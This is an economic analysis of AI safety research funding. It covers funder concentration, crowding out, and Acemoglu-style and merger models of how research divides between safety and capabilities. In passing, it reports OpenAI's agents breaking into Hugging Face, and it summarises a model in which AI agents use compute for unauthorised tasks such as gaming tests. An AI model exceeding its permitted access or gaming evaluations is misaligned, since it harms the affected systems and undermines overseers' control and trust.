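### What acknowledgements show

The LessWrong researchers who counted conference papers found that 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. Treating those 138 credits as a market gives an HHI of about 7,650, which is extremely concentrated, but this measures concentration among only three charitable funders. Only about 5 per cent of all the safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, and that share is a better guide to its place in safety research as a whole.

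Most of the growth in safety papers has come from people with no visible link to specialist safety organisations or funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the researchers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 retrievable papers (16 per cent) were. Papers without such a link rose from 4 to 804. Open Philanthropy's early grants may have helped make the subject respectable, but it can't be directing most of this work through its current grants.

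Acknowledgements miss some of the funder's influence. Coefficient supports MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. If none of those 48 credited Open Philanthropy, adding them would raise its share to about 7 per cent. Acknowledgements also don't include amounts, so a student's scholarship counts as much as a $10 million grant.

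### Money promised and money paid

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A commitment can cover several years, as with the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and the more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy models. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

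Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts charitable spending on climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million in charitable funding for AI safety and security, so Coefficient's $168 million would be roughly 22 to 37 per cent of the total. The true share is higher if the total includes policy grants that the $168 million leaves out.

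The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is much richer but has funded much less safety research. It held $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and granted about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of the $41 million went to 208 community groups, which received $40.5 million according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

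The foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. Across all its causes, it approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalising for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but Zaremba doesn't say how much would go to each.

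Government programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million (about $36 million) to 60 projects (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Coefficient gave as much to Redwood alone in November 2025. Applications to the Alignment Project have closed, and the institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

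AI companies also fund outside safety research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so adding company grants to government grants could count that money twice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes fellowships and academic partnerships at several companies but gives no totals.

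The largest promise comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. A month later it was worth $112 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The 40 per cent rise came from the higher share price, and none of the pledged money had been given. Anthropic's registration statement describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders haven't decided on recipients or dates, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares. The pledge should therefore count as zero in current safety funding.

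Anthropic has separately put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion in late November. It hasn't announced when the fund will start paying out, and much of the money may go to causes other than safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives as examples donations to traditional charities, direct payments to groups of people and help for workers affected by AI.

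Grants are still small compared with company research budgets. Coefficient's grants for 2025 totaled $351 million, while OpenAI's research spending was $19.18 billion. Even if all the grant money had paid for research and no one else had spent anything on AI research, the grants would have raised safety's share of the total by at most 1.8 percentage points.

### Paying for work that no market buys

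Redwood is the best example of a funder enlarging the field. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that this kind of safety infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record of company research supports him. Redwood pioneered research on control, which was missing from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues mapped and which the UK AI Security Institute later took up. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed expertise that charity had paid to develop, and asked Redwood to help analyse what had happened.

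Coefficient also funds public data on AI. It says companies have little commercial reason to publish good figures on AI's progress, and it funds Epoch AI to do so. It has also supported CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the early counts of safety papers. These groups have made it much easier to study concentration in AI, but some of the best evidence about concentrated funding therefore comes from organisations that rely on Coefficient.

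Other grants pay for things the market might have provided. Theorem, which develops tools for proving that AI-written code is correct, began as a research charity with Coefficient's support and is now a start-up with private investors. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its former participants work in AI safety and security, some at AI companies. Without the grants, those companies might have paid for more training themselves.

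### What a grant adds

Economists say that a grant crowds out other money when somebody else spends less because of it, and crowds in other money when somebody spends more. The amount a grant adds to safety research is

amount added = grant − other safety money withdrawn + other safety money attracted

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research, including $6 million on tools for monitoring its models. A foundation then gives an outside group $10 million to develop similar tools.

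| What the company does | Company's safety spending | All safety spending | Added by the grant | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no grant | $6m | $6m | – | 6% |
| Keeps its budget unchanged | $6m | $16m | $10m | 14.5% |
| Moves its $6m to capabilities | $0 | $10m | $4m | 9.1% |
| Moves $4m from capabilities to safety | $10m | $20m | $14m | 18.2% |

If the company would have spent the full $10 million on the tools anyway, and moves all of it to capabilities once the foundation pays, the grant adds nothing to safety research. The foundation has in effect funded $10 million of capabilities research, though its annual report would still list a $10 million safety grant.

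The risk that outside funding will replace company money is greatest for work that also helps a company's products. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because this work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. A foundation that pays for better human feedback or more reliable chatbots is therefore more likely to replace company money than one that pays for independent investigations. Investigators paid by a company would not be financially independent of it.

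Grants can also crowd out other safety work by drawing researchers away from it. Coefficient wants its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent, and it encourages staff at frontier companies to start their own projects. If a grant pays for 20 researchers and 8 of them leave company safety teams that don't replace them, the field gains 12. Those 8 may do more useful work outside, but counting grant-funded jobs would overstate the growth in safety research.

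Matching grants can crowd in money for one group without adding as much to safety research overall. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can lead Good Ventures to give roughly another dollar. A $1 million gift could then increase a grantee's budget by $2 million. But if Good Ventures would otherwise have given its $1 million to a different safety group, the field gains only $1 million.

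The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million as new partners joined, and almost half of the extra money came from OpenAI. Whether that was crowding in depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with its £5.6 million. OpenAI says it is continuing its own safety research, but outsiders can't tell whether the gift added to its safety budget or came out of it without figures for that budget before and after the gift.

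### How one funder could narrow the field

Smith reports that Coefficient's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason. Coefficient concentrates on worst-case risks from AI, so someone who wants to study how chatbots mislead patients, one of the subjects Strauss and colleagues found neglected, may have to find another funder.

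Coefficient provides some of the best evidence that its judgement has held the field back. It admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in capabilities had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. In the meantime, a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work. Good Ventures has also passed over certain conservative policy groups, and until 2025 it didn't plan to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. The conference count includes only two papers on AI welfare in eight years, though academics could have had many other reasons to avoid such an unusual subject.

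An analyst could test for narrowing by applying the HHI to research subjects. Across all 2,328 conference safety papers, the index for the 17 subjects is about 1,640, the same as if the papers were split evenly among about six subjects. The same calculation for the 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy would show whether its grantees cover a narrower range of subjects. Small samples look slightly more concentrated by chance, so the right comparison is about 1,710, the average for 120 papers picked at random.

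A high concentration index for the funder's papers wouldn't prove that the funder had narrowed the field. If a foundation paid only for control research, its papers would be as concentrated as possible, but the field would become more varied because hardly anyone else publishes on control at conferences. The analyst should therefore also calculate the index for the whole field with and without the funded papers.

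The Alignment Project's grants suggest that extra funders bring in different people. The grants support economists at Yale and MIT who are applying the theory of incentives to AI, and a Stanford team trying to make training results more predictable. But Coefficient also funds people beyond the usual safety researchers. It gave $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

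The two funders differ more clearly in how they decide. The Alignment Project sent its shortlisted proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. A typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. This faster process is valuable if powerful AI may arrive soon, but it also lets one or two people decide whether a project goes ahead based on mistaken beliefs.

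Reluctance to criticise the funder is the hardest effect to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no record. Grantees have criticised Coefficient on public forums, but those with the most to lose may still say nothing. An anonymous survey of researchers with and without its grants would be better evidence, as would comparing what the same people wrote before and after their grants ended.

### Ties to the companies

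Outside funders of safety research can also have ties to AI companies. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit laboratory, as part of more than $580 million it has spent on building the safety field. The grant was meant to improve safety, but it supported an organisation that later became one of the world's biggest spenders on capabilities research.

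The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger stake in a company's success, with $140 billion of equity in OpenAI. If a study it funded reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, that equity would lose $1.4 billion, more than ten times the value of the resilience grants the foundation was finalising. This gives the foundation a reason to avoid funding such studies, but doesn't prove that it avoids them.

According to Smith, Coefficient could face a similar problem with Anthropic, whose executives favour it. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. The stock behind Anthropic's benefit fund and its employee giving programme lost about $12 billion in value between the company's market debut on a Thursday and the following Monday.

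New donors may also spread decisions among fewer people than their number suggests. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. People other than Tuna and Moskovitz provided over $200 million of that, according to Stanford PACS, which is up to a fifth of the total. These donors have their own preferences, but they rely on the same staff to find and investigate projects. If Anthropic's employees give through Coefficient, the field will have many more donors, but perhaps the same number of people choosing its research.

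Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents shows that Coefficient's grantees can examine a frontier company's failures, although OpenAI invited the investigation. A critical investigation of Anthropic that Anthropic hadn't requested would be a harder test, because its staff may become some of Coefficient's largest donors.

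## Modelling the choice between safety and capabilities research

Counts of papers, people and chips show how organisations divide AI research, but not whether a different division would be better or whether concentration affects the division. Answering those questions requires a theory of why researchers choose one kind of work over another. Acemoglu's model of directed technical change is the natural candidate. He designed it for choices such as clean versus dirty energy, so applying it to AI safety means borrowing numbers from other industries and checking which assumptions still hold.

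### How the theory developed

Economists returned to Hicks's idea in the 1960s, but they assumed a rule for the direction of technical change, and Acemoglu points out that the exact form of the rule determined their results. In 1962, H. J. Habakkuk argued that nineteenth-century Americans developed technology that saved on scarce skilled labour. In the late 1990s, Acemoglu and Michael Kiley separately published models in which people choose research projects for profit. They wanted to explain why new industrial technology so often favoured educated workers. Acemoglu's 2023 version adds markups and externalities, and compares the market's choice with the best one for society.

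During the American Civil War, inventors responded to a change in demand as the theory predicts. The Union Navy's blockade cut Britain off from American cotton, so British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines couldn't handle. Walker Hanlon found that new patents surged for spinning machines, the only machines for which demand had changed, but not for weaving or other industries.

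### Building the model

Suppose businesses use safety products, such as monitoring tools, which depend on technology 1, and capable AI models, which depend on technology 2. Acemoglu measures how advanced a technology is by the number of specialised tools researchers have invented for it. These numbers are *N*₁ and *N*₂, and their ratio is *n* = *N*₂/*N*₁. A rise in *n* means capabilities technology has advanced faster than safety technology.

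A researcher who invents a tool earns the profit from it, which is the markup times the cost of making one tool times the number sold. The number of researchers is fixed, and each can work on either technology. They move to whichever pays better until both pay the same.

As capabilities advance, capable models become plentiful and their price falls relative to safety products. That makes capabilities research less profitable and pulls researchers back towards safety. The strength of the pull depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. If businesses readily switch to the cheaper product, a small fall in price is enough to sell all of it, and the pull is weak. Doubling *n* multiplies the relative profit on capabilities by 2^(−1/σ). (Strictly, σ describes the workers who use the two technologies, but it is above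 1 exactly when the elasticity between the products is.)

Path dependence has the opposite effect, because researchers in the more advanced field have more past work to build on and so invent more. The strength of path dependence is δ, which ranges from 0 to just under 1. Doubling *n* multiplies the relative productivity of capabilities researchers by 2^δ.

Putting the two forces together gives

pay of a capabilities researcher / pay of a safety researcher = *A* × *n*^(δ − 1/σ)

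where *A* collects everything else, including markups, customer demand and how hard each field is. With Acemoglu's estimates for industrial automation, σ is 1.69 and δ is 0.23. If *n* doubles, falling prices cut the relative pay of capabilities researchers by 34 per cent and path dependence raises it by 17 per cent. The net effect is a fall of 22 per cent, so some of them switch to safety. The market settles where the two kinds of researcher earn the same, which happens when *n* = *A*^(σ/(1 − δσ)).

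### Why one field can die out

Both fields survive only if the exponent δ − 1/σ is negative, so δ must be less than 1/σ, which is 0.59 when σ is 1.69. If δ were 0.7, doubling *n* would raise the relative pay of capabilities researchers by about 8 per cent. More researchers would then leave safety, raising *n* further, and the pay gap would keep growing.

Acemoglu proves this in his *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* by supposing that everybody works on one technology and asking whether a single researcher would gain by switching to the other. The researcher would always gain when δ is below 1/σ, because their product would be so scarce, and would never gain when δ is above 1/σ, because they would have too little past work to build on. In the second case, everyone could end up in safety or everyone in capabilities, and either outcome would last.

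In the dynamic version of the model, the starting point determines which field dominates. A funder could therefore permanently change the direction of research with a few years of grants, if they pushed safety past the tipping point. But when δ is below 1/σ, the market reverses the effect of temporary funding once it ends.

The dynamic version of the model also predicts that if a field falls behind its long-run level, every researcher in the economy will move into it until it catches up. This does not happen in real laboratories, where people have specialised skills and managers plan a year ahead. The model is therefore better for comparing long-run divisions of research than for predicting next year's.

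### What would be best for society

Acemoglu next imagines a planner who can move researchers between the technologies but can't change prices or tax harm. He chose this restriction because governments often lack the information or the political support to correct prices directly. The planner's best technology ratio, divided by the market's, is

best *n* / market *n* = [(μ₂/μ₁)⁻¹ × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

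Here μ is the markup and τ is the externality, meaning the harm a technology does to outsiders as a fraction of the value it adds. If τ₂ is 0.2, each advance in capabilities does harm equal to a fifth of the value it adds. A technology that helps outsiders has a negative τ.

A markup of μ means that μ/(1 + μ) of the price is profit, so the first two terms in the brackets are the safety product's profit margin divided by the capable model's. Researchers care about profit, while the planner cares about everything that customers gain. If 37.5 per cent of what customers pay for capabilities is profit, but only 28.6 per cent of what they pay for safety, the market rewards capabilities researchers too much for each dollar of value they create.

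The exponent then enlarges the difference. With σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, it is 1.69/(1 − 0.39), or 2.76. If the terms in brackets come to 0.9, the best technology ratio is 0.9^2.76, or 0.75, times the market's. A 10 per cent mismatch in incentives therefore justifies a 25 per cent change in the ratio of technologies.

### Checking the formula on automation

Acemoglu estimated σ and δ from automation patents in 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Countries with ageing populations have fewer people available for manual work, which makes automation more profitable. He found that a 1 per cent increase in ageing was associated with a shift of about 1.14 per cent towards automation technology in the long run, and that past patents in a field made new ones somewhat easier to produce.

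He assumed equal markups, so the markup terms cancel out, and set τ₂ at 0.07 for the harm that automation does to workers. The formula gives

(1 − 0.07)^2.76 = 0.82

The best ratio of automation to other technology is therefore 18 per cent below the market's, which matches the published figure. Other versions of the estimate with the same externality give ratios as low as 0.34. Acemoglu puts the welfare loss at only about 1 per cent in the main estimate, and he asks readers to treat all these results with ample caution.

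The externality needs more caution than the formula. Acemoglu's *Online Appendices* gives the calculation as

0.15 × (1/0.63) × 0.39 × 0.73 ≈ 0.07

The 0.15 is the typical loss of pay after losing a job, 0.63 is the fraction of the population in work, 0.39 is the fall in that figure for each extra robot per thousand workers, and 0.73 is the stock of robots. The 0.39 must be in percentage points, because otherwise one more robot per thousand workers would cut employment from 63 per cent of the population to 24 per cent. The calculation therefore appears to mix percentage points with fractions. Converting the 0.39 to a fraction (0.0039) gives an externality of about 0.0007 and a ratio of 0.998, which is almost no distortion.

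This problem doesn't affect the formula or the estimates of σ and δ, which come from the patent data. But it makes automation poor evidence that markets badly misdirect research. His estimates for health care and energy use other data for markups and externalities.

### An invented example for AI

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 work on safety and 9,000 on capabilities, so safety's share of staff is 10 per cent. Assume that this is the market equilibrium and that σ and δ have the same values as for automation.

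The formula gives a ratio of technologies, which an analyst has to convert into a ratio of researchers. Because of path dependence, a field with more researchers also gets more from each of them, so the researcher ratio needs to change less than the technology ratio. It changes by the technology ratio to the power 1 − δ (0.77 here).

The table compares an externality of 0.2 from capabilities, markups of 0.4 for safety and 0.6 for capabilities, and the externality and markups together. The middle columns show what the planner would multiply the market's ratios by.

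| Inputs | Value in brackets | Technology ratio | Researcher ratio | Best safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality only | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 15% |
| Different markups only | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 24% |

In the last row, the planner wants 9 × 0.35, or about 3.1, capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Safety's share is then 1/(1 + 3.1), or 24 per cent, which means moving about 1,400 people from capabilities to safety.

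Forgetting the conversion to researchers is an easy mistake, and gives a best share of 30 per cent instead of 24. Dividing the 10 per cent safety share by 0.35, which gives 29 per cent, is also wrong because the formula applies to the ratio of capabilities to safety. The analyst has to convert the share to a ratio, apply the formula, and convert the result back to a share.

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured separate markups for safety and capabilities, the externality is a guess, and σ and δ come from patents for industrial machinery. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time from the last case.

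| Change | Best safety share |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| No path dependence (δ = 0) | 20% |
| Stronger path dependence (δ = 0.5) | 62% |
| Safety and capabilities are complements (σ = 0.8) | 14% |
| Safety research also benefits outsiders (τ₁ = −0.2) | 32% |
| Safety products have a markup of only 0.1 | 78% |

Both alternative values of δ are within two standard errors of Acemoglu's estimate, so his data are consistent with a best share of either 20 or 62 per cent. The largest figures are the least reliable because the formula treats τ as fixed, but τ depends on prices, which would change a lot if most researchers switched fields.

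The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The harms to third parties described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that τ₂ is above zero. There is also reason to expect a low markup on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others. A company can't charge much for a safety method that its rivals can copy from a paper. But if capabilities methods are just as easy to copy, copying wouldn't favour either field.

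### Where concentration enters

The formula doesn't include the number of research teams. A researcher working alone ignores how much each discovery helps others in the same field. If all the researchers in a field formed one consortium, it would count that benefit and value an extra researcher 1/(1 − δ) times as much, or about 1.3 times when δ is 0.23. But the increase is the same in safety and capabilities, so it cancels out. Acemoglu notes in a footnote that the division of researchers stays the same if the scientists in each field form consortia.

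This result requires a fixed number of researchers and equal path dependence in both fields. If δ were higher for capabilities, merging the teams in each field would draw people away from safety. The footnote also doesn't cover a company that does both kinds of research and can consider how its safety work affects sales of its models.

Concentration matters in this model when it changes markups. Competitors can copy any tool, but at a higher cost than the owner's, so the owner sets a price just low enough to keep them out. The markup is smaller when competitors' costs are closer to the owner's. If their costs are high enough, the owner can charge the full monopoly price, which gives the highest markup the model allows. Up to that point, raising the markup on one technology always attracts research to it, even though customers buy less.

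Suppose markups are 0.4 for both safety and capabilities, 10 per cent of researchers work on safety, and labour makes up 40 per cent of production costs. A leading company then buys up its imitators. If only the capabilities markup rises to 0.6, the safety share falls to about 7 per cent. If both markups rise to 0.6, the share stays at 10 per cent. If only the safety markup rises to 0.6, the share rises to about 14 per cent. Someone who knows only that the market has become more concentrated can't tell which of these will happen.

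Even the step from concentration to markups is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. An efficient company can win customers by cutting prices, which raises concentration and may lower markups. An analyst should therefore look for data on prices and costs rather than infer markups from a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and should be even more careful with an index based on research spending.

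Acemoglu mentions another way large companies can affect the direction of research, but he leaves it out of the formula because it is hard to measure. He thinks dominant companies, along with ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, have pushed AI too far towards automating human work. If researchers believe that only one approach can succeed, they will neglect the others regardless of markups. The formula also leaves out rivalry between companies, which Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

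### Safety may be a complement to capabilities

A σ of 1.69 implies that safety and capabilities are substitutes, so when capable models become cheaper, businesses spend a larger share of their budgets on them and a smaller share on safety products. Such substitution is doubtful for many uses of AI. For example, a bank that gives a more capable AI agent access to its accounts probably needs more monitoring. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could even hold back capabilities, because people can't make good use of uncontrollable systems in automated research or products.

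If σ is below 1, both fields always survive, since δ never reaches 1. The market also corrects itself more strongly. With σ at 0.8, doubling *n* halves the relative pay of capabilities researchers, compared with a cut of 22 per cent in the automation case. Because the market already rewards safety research for being scarce, the planner has less to correct, and the best safety share in the example falls from 24 to 14 per cent.

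That reward exists only for kinds of safety that customers will pay for. The bank will pay for a tool that stops an agent from emptying its accounts, and it will pay more as agents become more capable. It has much less reason to pay for research that prevents the same model from helping a stranger attack a hospital. Some safety research could therefore complement capabilities while other safety research has hardly any market, and a single σ would describe neither well.

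Research on agriculture suggests a way to test whether σ is above or below 1 in AI. After the Dust Bowl damaged soil in the American Midwest in the 1930s, Jacob Moscona found that agricultural innovation shifted towards the crops that had suffered most. Acemoglu takes this as evidence that σ is below 1 in farming, because if σ were above 1, inventors would have moved to healthier crops. Similarly, if a new kind of attack made existing AI safety tools less effective and companies responded by putting more researchers on safety, that would suggest σ is below 1 there too.

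### Safety may have no market of its own

In Acemoglu's model, researchers sell separate products at separate prices. AI companies usually sell safety as part of an AI model, so an analyst can't find a separate price for safety or calculate its markup.

A company can earn money by making its AI model safer. In Tsoy's model, businesses bear the cost of accidents, so the provider can negotiate a higher fee for a safer product, but the increase covers only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would save each of five businesses $2 million, and bargaining gives the provider half of those savings. The provider would collect $5 million more in fees, so it would turn down the training if it cost $7 million, even though its customers would save $10 million.

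In a case like this, an analyst could replace the profit margin in Acemoglu's formula with the fraction of the benefit that the provider collects. The analyst would need the corresponding fraction for capabilities, and would also have to account for the businesses' own spending on safety.

The reward for safety also depends on who the customers are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) distinguishes between sales to businesses, consumers and governments, and AI companies' use of their own models. It finds that these markets differ in how much safety and security they demand. A company that moved into a market with stricter customers might do more safety research even if its markups and number of competitors stayed the same.

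### Computing power may replace researchers

Acemoglu's model has a fixed number of researchers, but AI companies can increasingly buy the equivalent of more researchers by running AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts these "effective researchers" by multiplying the computing power used to run the models by an adjustment for how capable the models are.

Estimates of how well computing power can replace people vary widely. In one analysis of AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the elasticity of substitution between research computing and human thinking at 2.58, which makes replacement easy. A second analysis, based on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of the largest models, gives an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers would be little use without more large experiments. *Efficiency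 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes an intermediate position, in which AI can do some research tasks but can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the others.

The formula still holds as the supply of researchers grows, because the total doesn't affect the division between fields. If AI doubled everybody's productivity, the safety share would stay the same, but it would change if AI helped one field more than the other. Suppose AI made capabilities researchers 50 per cent more productive and didn't help safety researchers, perhaps because a computer can check a test score more easily than whether a model is honest. In the invented example, the market's safety share would fall from 10 to about 7 per cent. The best share would also fall, from 24 to about 18 per cent, because the planner too would want to use the more productive researchers.

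The model's results also cover only the allocation of researchers, not chips. A planner who moved 1,400 researchers to safety without giving them any chips might achieve little, especially if the estimate of zero for large experiments is right.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No model from these years appears to apply Acemoglu's equations directly to safety and capabilities research. The closest ones are also about the direction of research or spending, but the people in them face a different choice.

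Gan adds a third use for computing power, serving customers, so a company can do more safety research without doing less capabilities research. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose. Taking chips from customers for safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will use to serve them once it finishes developing those models.

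In Gan's main scenario, customers are the cheaper source if they can use all the released chips. Capabilities research becomes the cheaper source once it takes up more than 64 per cent of computing. Gan compares this threshold with the share of Anthropic's computing expense that wasn't spent on serving paying customers, which was at least 73 per cent, and concludes that capabilities research should be the source. But not all of that expense was for research, so capabilities research's share could be below 64 per cent.

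Gan calculates that spending more on safety early, using chips diverted from customers, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption. If the starting risk were 25 per cent, it would fall to 14 per cent. In the model, a regulator makes the decision and companies don't respond to markups, so it can help to set a target for safety research but can't predict how concentration would affect that research.

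Gan also reviews growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which society moves research towards safety as it gets richer, provided that extra consumption quickly loses its value. If these models are right, the safety share could rise over time for reasons unrelated to concentration, and an analyst comparing an early year with a late one would have to allow for this.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies companies whose AI agents waste computing power on unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a test. More waste raises the risk of a loss that affects the whole economy. Companies can pay for verification, which makes their agents less likely to misbehave, but each ignores the benefit to the others. Acemoglu's model has the same kind of externality, although Pinter looks at spending on AI in use rather than on research.

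The effect of more verification depends on what happens to spending on AI capacity. If all companies verify more and keep the same capacity, their agents do more useful work, which raises demand for labour and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful work by AI less profitable, so some of the improvement disappears, and people don't necessarily end up better off. In Pinter's model, companies can avoid this problem if they all shift a little spending from capacity to verification.

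*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models how to divide a fixed pool of scientists between two technologies when nobody yet knows which is harmful. The case for moving money away from a harmful technology is weaker in this model. AI inspired the model, but the choice is between two competing designs, not between safety and capabilities.

If each advance in a design adds 10 units of value and harm, if it occurs, costs 15, society should abandon a harmful design after one advance but keep using it after two, when it is worth 20. Putting more scientists on the leading design can therefore be better insurance than developing an alternative. Gans also finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than banning a line of research, because liability gives them a reason to consider the harm before anyone has confirmed it.

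This argument works when the benefit of a better product can outweigh the harm, as in the example, where a benefit of 20 exceeds a cost of 15. It wouldn't apply to the catastrophes that many safety researchers worry about, where no better product would make up for the loss and no company would survive to pay compensation.

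## Working out what changes when fewer organisations decide

In Acemoglu's formula, concentration changes the safety share only through markups. The formula leaves out how one company's research plans affect its rivals' chances, an effect that depends on the number of independent companies. *Mergers and innovation portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2022) studies this effect by comparing how companies divide research between two projects before and after a merger. Its example is drug development, but the two projects can equally be capabilities and safety.

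### Two prizes and a fixed budget

Every company has a research budget of one unit. It spends a fraction *c* on capabilities and the rest, *s*, on safety. Each project has a single prize, the profit from winning, and losers get nothing.

Winning works like a raffle in which research buys tickets, but some of the tickets in the drum are blank. A more difficult project has more blanks. If all the companies together spend *C* on capabilities and the project's difficulty is *ε*, then

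a company's chance of winning the capabilities prize = *c* / (*C* + *ε*)

The chance of winning the safety prize has the same form, with *s* and *S* in place of *c* and *C*.

A company that moves money from safety to capabilities makes its rivals less likely to win the capabilities prize and more likely to win the safety prize. A 2019 working paper with the same title calls these effects business stealing and business giving, and sets out the equations. An independent company ignores both effects. After a merger, a company cares about its new partner's chances, so it takes both effects on that partner into account.

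Moraga-González and colleagues prove that the merged company moves money to the project with the lower ratio of profit to difficulty. Competition had drawn too much money into the other project, where each company raised its own chance of winning largely by lowering its rivals' chances. The remaining rivals move money the other way, but not enough to cancel the change.

### Four companies, then fewer

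Suppose there are four companies. Both projects have a difficulty of 2, and the prizes are $1.5 billion for capabilities and $1 billion for safety. The ratio of prize to difficulty is 0.75 for capabilities and 0.5 for safety, so a merger should favour safety.

Each company moves money until the last dollar earns the same in both projects. For four identical companies, this happens when

1.5 × (3*c* + 2) / (4*c* + 2)² = (3*s* + 2) / (4*s* + 2)²

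With *c* at 0.675 and *s* at 0.325, both sides come to about 0.273. The safety share is therefore 32.5 per cent.

Suppose two of the companies merge and keep both budgets. If one of the merged laboratories moves 1 per cent of its budget from capabilities to safety, its own expected profit hardly changes, because it had already split its budget to maximise that profit. But the other laboratory's expected profit rises by about $460,000 because of the cut in capabilities spending and falls by about $300,000 because of the increase in safety spending. The merged company gains about $160,000 overall, so it keeps moving money to safety until the gain disappears.

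The new balance has to satisfy one equation for the merged company and one for each rival. Here *c* and *s* are the fractions chosen by each rival, and *C* and *S* are totals for the whole industry:

merged company: 1.5 × (2*c* + 2) / (*C* + 2)² = (2*s* + 2) / (*S* + 2)²

each rival: 1.5 × (*C* − *c* + 2) / (*C* + 2)² = (*S* − *s* + 2) / (*S* + 2)²

The solution is *C* = 2.67, *S* = 1.33, *c* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.30. Safety's share of all four budgets is 1.33/4, or 33.3 per cent. The two rivals together spend 0.60 of the 1.33, and the merged company spends the remaining 0.73, or 36.6 per cent of its two units.

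A single owner of all four laboratories has no rivals to take chances from. It only has to balance the chance of winning each prize at all, which gives

(*C* + 2) / (*S* + 2) = √1.5

Since *C* and *S* add up to 4, *S* is about 1.60 and the safety share is 39.9 per cent.

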